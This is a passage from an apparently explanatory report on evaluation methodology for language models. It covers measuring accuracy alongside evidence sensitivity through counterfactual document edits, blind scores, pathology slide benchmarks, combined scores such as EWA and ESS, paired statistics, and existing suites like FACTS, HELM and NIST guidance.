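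2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%

of pairs. Grading the sham or reworded answers in the same way includes this error in the noise floor. It does not help if the grader makes more mistakes on edited documents, for example because it knows the real-world answer and marks the edited one wrong. To detect that, people need to check a sample of grades from each condition.

Some errors arise before grading, when a program fails to read the model's output. Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked models to describe a grid-world scene in a fixed data format. At first, their program could read only 21% of Gemini 3 Flash's responses, and 9% of all its responses met the standard for a good description. After they fixed how the outputs were produced and routed, the program could read 99% of responses, and 45% of all responses met the standard.

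How unreadable answers are counted also affects the score. In one set of 18 pairs, Kimi K2.5 accepted seven successful runs, which is 39% of all the pairs but 50% of the 14 pairs in which both answers were readable. In a test of evidence sensitivity, counting an unreadable answer as a change would make an unreliable model look sensitive.

### Testing the measures themselves

Researchers can check a measure by applying it to cases where they know the right result. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this for measures of whether a model's explanation reflects its reasoning. They gave two copies of a model different false beliefs that lead to the same answer. If one copy believes that Berlin is the capital of France and the other believes that London is, both will say that Paris is not, but for different reasons. The explanation "because Berlin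 is the capital of France" is therefore faithful for the first copy but not the second.

A good measure should give the faithful explanation a higher score than the unfaithful one. The share of *n* pairs in which it does so is its *causal diagnosticity*:

D = (number of pairs with score(faithful) > score(unfaithful)) / *n*.

A measure that gives random scores on a continuous scale would have a diagnosticity of 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, across four tasks. No measure consistently scored above 0.5. The most reliable one, which rewords part of the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, was significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight model-task pairs.

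Another measure replaces the reasoning with dots and records how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. On fact-checking questions, its diagnosticity was 0.82 for Qwen and 0.28 for Gemma, so it usually picked the right explanation for Qwen and the wrong one for Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that results for some of these measures vary because models react to unnatural text, the same problem that black rectangles cause in images.

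Measures that give only a yes or a no did far worse than those that track probabilities. The yes-or-no version of the dots measure had a diagnosticity of 0.008 for Qwen on the same questions. This figure exaggerates the measure's weakness, because a yes-or-no measure often gives both explanations the same score and the formula counts ties as failures. For the same reason, scoring each explanation by a fair coin flip would give a diagnosticity of only 0.25.

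The benchmark depends on models adopting the false beliefs. A separate check suggested that models mostly did so for fact-checking but often did not for an analogy task, so the analogy results deserve little weight.

These measures concern explanations, but testers can check measures of evidence sensitivity in the same way. One check is Sabbaghziarani and colleagues' frozen-answer adversary, which never uses its evidence and so should get no credit from a sound measure. Yang and colleagues also ran the opposite check, swapping the patient's gender and asking "Is this patient male?", so that the answer had to change. Two Llama models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than after rewording, and all five measures detected the effect. When they instead raised the patient's age by one year, which should not affect the answer, only one measure showed an effect, and only barely.

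They also simulated effects of known size by adding random shifts to a model's real outputs. Measures based on probabilities detected moderate effects that measures based on final answers mostly missed. For one question, the model had answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, and two of the final-answer measures never detected an effect, however large it was. A model may therefore be sensitive even when such a measure detects nothing.

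## How an evaluation suite should report both measures

Accuracy and sensitivity scores can each mislead on their own, but reporting both side by side for the same questions reveals many of their errors. An evaluation suite, the set of tests that a developer or outside tester runs on every model, needs eight numbers to describe how a model uses its documents.

### Eight numbers

| Number | Question it answers | When a tester can drop it |
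|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original items | How often is the model right with ordinary documents? | Never |
| Blind score | How often is it right with no document? | If users always supply one |
| Score with isolated gold evidence | How often is it right with only the decisive passage? | If the documents are short |
| Counterfactual accuracy | How often does it follow a document that supports a different answer? | Never |
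| Answer retention | How often does it repeat a right answer that an edit has made wrong? | Never, because it needs no extra runs |
| Stability under paraphrase | How often does its answer stay the same when only the wording changes? | Never |
| Abstention after deletion | How often does it decline when the decisive passage is missing? | If users' documents always contain the answer |
| Noise floor on reruns | How often does its answer change when nothing has changed? | If the paraphrase test is in place |

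A full report takes seven runs of every question: one with the original document, a repeat of that run, and one with each of the other five versions of the evidence. Answer retention and pair accuracy each compare two of these runs, so neither needs extra runs.

A tester limited to three runs should use the original, edited and paraphrased documents. The original shows whether the model is right, the edited version shows whether it follows a changed fact, and the paraphrase shows how many of its answer changes could come from wording alone. Reruns of the same document are the easiest to skip, because an answer that varies at random will also vary after a paraphrase.

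### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models each answer 80% of the original questions correctly. Reader relies on its documents, Recaller relies mostly on prior knowledge, and All-rounder has broad prior knowledge but usually follows a document when given one.

| Measure | Reader | Recaller | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original items | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Blind score | 35% | 74% | 70% |
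| Score with isolated gold evidence | 92% | 82% | 88% |
| Counterfactual accuracy | 78% | 30% | 70% |
| Answer retention | 3% | 60% | 10% |
| Stability under paraphrase | 93% | 97% | 94% |
| Abstention after deletion | 85% | 10% | 25% |
| Noise floor on reruns | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| *Pair accuracy* | 74% | 28% | 66% |

A developer can use the gold-evidence scores to decide what to fix. Reader would gain 12 points from a search tool that returned only the decisive passage, while Recaller would gain two.

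Which model is best depends on the documents it will meet. Consider three jobs:

- *Contract review*: 70% of contracts have the usual terms, 20% have an unusual one, and 10% leave the term out, so that the right response is "not stated".
- *Help desk*: the search tool finds an ordinary page for 60% of questions, a page with a fact that has changed since the model's training for 20%, and nothing for the other 20%. Users want an answer even then.
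- *Forum search*: 80% of pages give the right answer and 20% give a false one.

A tester can estimate each model's accuracy by weighting the numbers in the report. For Reader on contracts, this gives

0.7 × 80% + 0.2 × 78% + 0.1 × 85% = 80.1%.

The help-desk estimate uses the blind score where the search finds nothing. For false forum pages, it uses the share of all questions on which the model keeps a right answer despite the page. That share is 80% times the model's answer retention.

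| Job | Reader | Recaller | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract review | **80.1%** | 63.0% | 72.5% |
| Help desk | 70.6% | 68.8% | **76.0%** |
| Forum search | 64.5% | **73.6%** | 65.6% |

Each model does better at one job, because high retention is a fault in contract review and an advantage in forum search. A suite should therefore report retention without labeling it good or bad for all users. These estimates assume that a model responds to real documents as it does to the test documents, which a developer should check on a sample from the job the model will do.

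### A working suite for pathology

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues built a suite that reports several of these numbers in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026). It tests models that answer questions about whole-slide images, which are tissue scans of up to billions of pixels. In a first experiment on 129 lymph-node slides, they asked 17 models about the spread of cancer and showed them the whole slide, the region a person had marked as diseased, or a blank image. Most models gave the same predictions in all three conditions.

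The CleanSlide benchmark has 148,654 four-option questions about 9,985 slides from a public cancer collection. The training and test slides share no patients or contributing institutions, because a simple classifier can recognise the institution from a slide's features. The team also rewrote questions that gave away the answer. For example, one question asked for a tumour's grade but mentioned its "moderate differentiation", which nearly states the grade.

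A text-only model still answered 41% of the questions correctly, against 25% by chance. Zhang and colleagues kept these questions because pathologists also draw on what they know about common diagnoses. To separate this knowledge from reading the slide, they report accuracy on three layers of the test:

- *Layer A* has all 28,923 test questions.
- *Layer B* has the 13,717 questions that three general-purpose models got wrong by plurality vote without the slide.
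- *Layer C* has the 2,501 questions that every one of seven models got wrong without the slide.

The table shows five of the 14 models, with all figures in percent. PairSlide is the team's own model, and one version of SlideChat was trained on the same data.

| Model | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C | Blind score on Layer B | Evidence-Weighted Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairSlide | 77.8 | 67.4 | 46.8 | 57.8 | 15.3 |
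| SlideChat, retrained | 75.2 | 62.7 | 42.9 | 56.1 | 9.4 |
| SlideChat | 62.0 | 44.7 | 8.8 | 41.0 | 2.8 |
| WSI-LLaVA | 54.0 | 46.6 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.4 | 22.1 | 11.8 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

SlideChat scored 8.8% on Layer C, far below chance, because it was one of the seven models used to select the layer. As in the B-Clean filter, that selection had already removed every question SlideChat could answer blind. Such a layer gives a fair comparison only between models that were not used to select it.

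#### Evidence-Weighted Accuracy

The last column combines accuracy with the gain from the slide. If A is a model's accuracy on Layer B with the slide and B its blind score on the same questions, then

EWA = A × max(0, (A − B) / (1 − B)).

The fraction is the accuracy gain from the slide divided by the largest possible gain. PairSlide gained 9.6 of a possible 42.2 points, or 22.7%, and multiplying that by its accuracy of 67.35% gives 15.3%. The paper's abstract calls this a 15.29% gain from image evidence, but the slides raised accuracy by only 9.6 points.

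#### Pairs of real slides

The counterfactual test uses two real slides because nobody can convincingly edit a tumour out of a gigapixel scan. The slides come from different patients with the same type of cancer, treated at the same institution, whose pathology reports differ on one finding, such as whether the tumour contains dead tissue. The suite gives the model the same question about both slides and computes two measures.

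*Paired sensitivity* sums the absolute differences between the model's answer probabilities on the two slides, then averages these sums over all pairs. It ranges from 0 to 2. It ignores whether the probabilities move toward the correct answer, so a model that reacts to a difference in staining can also score high.

*Directional accuracy* covers only pairs where the model answers the two slides differently and one of its answers is right for the first slide. It is the share of these pairs in which the model gives that answer to the first slide rather than the second. If the model's answers changed for reasons unrelated to the finding, the score would be 50%.

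The team used these measures to test a training method that rewards a model for assigning each answer a higher probability on the slide where it is true. A control started from the same model and trained for the same 2,000 steps without this reward.

| Measure | Control | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Paired sensitivity | 0.084 | 0.108 |
| Directional accuracy | 60.5% | 65.5% |
| Evidence-Weighted Accuracy | 12.6% | 15.3% |

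Only the rise in paired sensitivity is clear, since the confidence intervals for the other two measures overlap. It is also small in absolute terms. A score of 0.108 means that the model moved about 5 percentage points of probability between answers when the finding changed. Even a perfect model would not change its answer on every pair, because a pathology report describes the whole specimen while a slide shows only one section.

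Neither paired measure shows how often a model is right on both slides, which is what a hospital would want to know. Zhang and colleagues report a strict score of this kind for ordinary photographs. After the same kind of training, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 81.0% of single questions correctly but got all four answers right in only 39.8% of the groups that asked two questions about each of two photographs.

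The answer key also contains errors. The team estimates that 85.6% of the questions from older benchmarks have a medically correct key, based on a sample that pathologists checked. The team reports that rescoring or leaving out the faulty families of questions barely changes the models' accuracy.

### What a combined score hides

Bhat and Yamasaki (2026), in *Consistent Yet Wrong*, also multiply an accuracy measure by a second quantity. They asked models for the distance in metres between two objects in a picture, and showed each pair of objects from two to ten viewpoints. The true distance is the same from every viewpoint, so a correct model should repeat its answer, but a model that always answers "2 metres" does so too. Their Evidence Sensitivity Score is

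ESS = mean error × share of the most common answer.

Despite its name, a lower score is better.

| Model | Mean error | Share of the most common answer | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth (a depth-estimation program) | 4.59 m | 1.0% | 0.05 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 m | 19.4% | 1.21 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 m | 40.1% | 2.58 |

The two language models have almost the same error, so accuracy alone would not reveal the difference between them. Qwen2-VL-7B gave the same distance for 40% of the 1,308 questions, so its ESS is twice as high as the other model's.

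Of the two combined scores, a good EWA requires both high accuracy and a large gain from the image, but a good ESS requires only a small error or varied answers. A program that printed random distances to three decimal places might have a mean error of 20 metres, with its most common answer making up 0.1% of the total. Its ESS would be 0.02, better than ZoeDepth's. ESS also doesn't compare answers across different evidence, so it measures how repetitive a model is, not how sensitive. Bhat and Yamasaki describe the score as heuristic and publish both of its parts.

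EWA is closer to evidence sensitivity, but quite different models can have the same EWA. A model that scores 60% with the image and 40% without it has an EWA of 20%, as does one that scores 80% with the image and about 73% without it. EWA is also zero whenever images lower accuracy. On a second set of slides, one model, SmartPath-R1, fell from 51.2% to 48.2% accuracy when it received the images, but its EWA is the same as if they had made no difference.

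A blind score that is too low inflates EWA. Qwen3-VL-8B has a higher EWA than SlideChat, although it is right half as often on Layer B. Qwen3-VL-8B was used to help select the questions in that layer, and the selection removed most of the ones it could answer blind, which left it with a blind score of 3.1%.

EWA also penalises a model for what it already knows. The three invented models would score 55% (Reader), 27% (All-rounder) and 18% (Recaller). All-rounder's score is much closer to Recaller's than to Reader's, though it follows more than twice as many edits as Recaller. The blind score shows that All-rounder often doesn't need the document, but only a test with edited documents can show that it would follow them.

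### Statistics for paired tests

Accuracy and sensitivity should come from the same questions, and so should the scores of any two models under comparison. Suppose one model follows 70% of 500 edits and another follows 66%. If they had answered separate sets of 500 questions, the four-point difference would have a standard error of 2.9 points and could easily be chance. Suppose instead that they answered the same questions, with only the first model right on 8% and only the second right on 4%. The standard error is then

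√[(0.08 + 0.04 − 0.04²) / 500] ≈ 1.5 points,

and the same difference is fairly good evidence that the first model is better.

Xia applies this to the comparison of evidence conditions. For each question, the protocol subtracts the score with the full text from the score with retrieved passages. It then randomly resamples the questions with replacement 5,000 times, recomputing the average difference each time, to obtain a confidence interval. For analyses with several comparisons, Xia applies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows.

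Questions about the same document are not independent, because a model that misreads the document may get all of them wrong. With *m* questions per document and a correlation of ρ between their results, *n* questions carry only as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For 1,000 questions with five per document and a correlation of 0.3, this is about 455. Testers should therefore resample whole documents with all their questions. Zhang and colleagues resample patients for this reason, since one patient can account for several slides and many questions.

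The tester must also fix the edits before any model answers them, so that the selection can't favour one model. Xia chose the test items by rules that did not depend on any model's output and stored them in fixed files. The tester must likewise fix the rule for choosing settings in advance. Zhang and colleagues decided beforehand that they would use separate validation data to choose the weight of their paired training, taking the version with the highest sensitivity among those whose accuracy was not significantly below the control's.

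An evaluation suite should report results separately for each type of edit, because an average depends on the proportion of each type in the test. A model that follows 90% of edits to numbers and 10% of edits to negations scores 82% on a test with nine number edits for every negation edit, but 50% on a test with equal numbers of each. Such gaps occur in practice, for example between the failed-treatment edits and the surgery edits in Turk's cancer study.

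### Current suites and guidance

Google's suite for factual accuracy comes close to reporting both measures. As Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe it, one test asks factual questions without any tools, another asks for long answers based on a document, a third requires web searches and a fourth uses images. The headline FACTS Score is the average of the four. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.1 and GPT-5 scored 61.8, which hides a large difference between them:

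| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 63.2 | 55.8 |
| Supplied document | 74.2 | 69.6 |
| Web search | 63.9 | 77.7 |
| Images | 46.9 | 44.1 |

Cheng and colleagues publish all four scores and recommend looking at them separately. But the test without tools can't serve as a blind score for the test with documents, because the two use different questions. In the document test, a judge model checks whether the answer agrees with the document, so an answer from prior knowledge passes if it agrees. The search test excludes questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, but other models may still know some of those answers. None of the four tests edits a document so that a different answer becomes correct.

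HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite for language models, originally included such edits for tasks that already had contrast sets. An erratum to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) describes what amounted to an accidental blind test, in which a bug left out context that questions in two benchmarks depended on. Fixing the bug caused only "slight changes to some scores". The models may have answered many of these questions without the context, or there may have been too few questions to affect the scores much. A routine blind score would have distinguished these explanations and probably exposed the bug sooner. HELM is unlikely to add one now, since it has no fixed schedule for new releases under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

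In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the advice to publish item-level results and qualify claims, but objects that the draft concentrates on capability. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 leading models and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. They want every test to include several runs and reworded prompts.

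These additions would measure the noise floor and stability under paraphrase, but not evidence sensitivity. All the proposed variations leave the right answer unchanged, so a model that ignored its documents could easily pass them. Recaller scores best of the three invented models on both measures.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is shared advice from nine national governments and the European Union, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring, measure its components separately, and keep the questions they use for tuning apart from those they use for the final score. It also recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the method before collecting data. When a test supplies a document, the model's prior knowledge and its use of the document are clearly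 separate components, but the advice includes no test that withholds or edits the document.

In a second report, AI 800-3, NIST analysed 22 models on three benchmarks with a method that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. The method often gave more precise results than current techniques. An evaluation suite could apply it to original and edited questions together.

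Any benchmark that supplies evidence should be required to also report results for the same questions with the evidence withheld and with it edited. Developers could include those results in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

### Cost, leaked edits and the single number

A suite can limit the six additional runs to a random sample of its questions. With 2,000 questions and a sample of 300, the total is 2,000 + 6 × 300 = 3,800 runs. That is less than twice the 2,000 runs of a plain accuracy test, whereas running every question seven times would take 14,000. A counterfactual accuracy of 50% on 300 pairs has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, which is small enough to tell Reader from Recaller but not to rank two similar models. Writing the 300 edits by hand at three minutes each would take 15 hours, plus the time to check them.

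Public edits can leak into training data, like any other test item. A model could then learn both answers to a question, although it would still need something in the document to tell it which one to give. FACTS keeps part of every test private and has Kaggle, a Google-owned data science platform, run all the models. Defense One (2026) reported that NIST has also begun to test image models on data they have not seen. As a further defence, a program can insert a new value into the document for each round of testing. If a contract gives 47 days this month and 52 the next, memorising the first answer will not help with the second. A large gap between scores on old and new values would also reveal the leak.

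Leaderboards still have to be sorted by something, and pair accuracy is the best single measure because it is the strictest. But it would rank Reader first, with 74%, and Reader is the right choice for contract review but not for the help desk or forum search. A leaderboard could sort by pair accuracy by default and let users enter their own mixture of ordinary, changed, missing and false documents to reorder the models by expected accuracy on that mixture.
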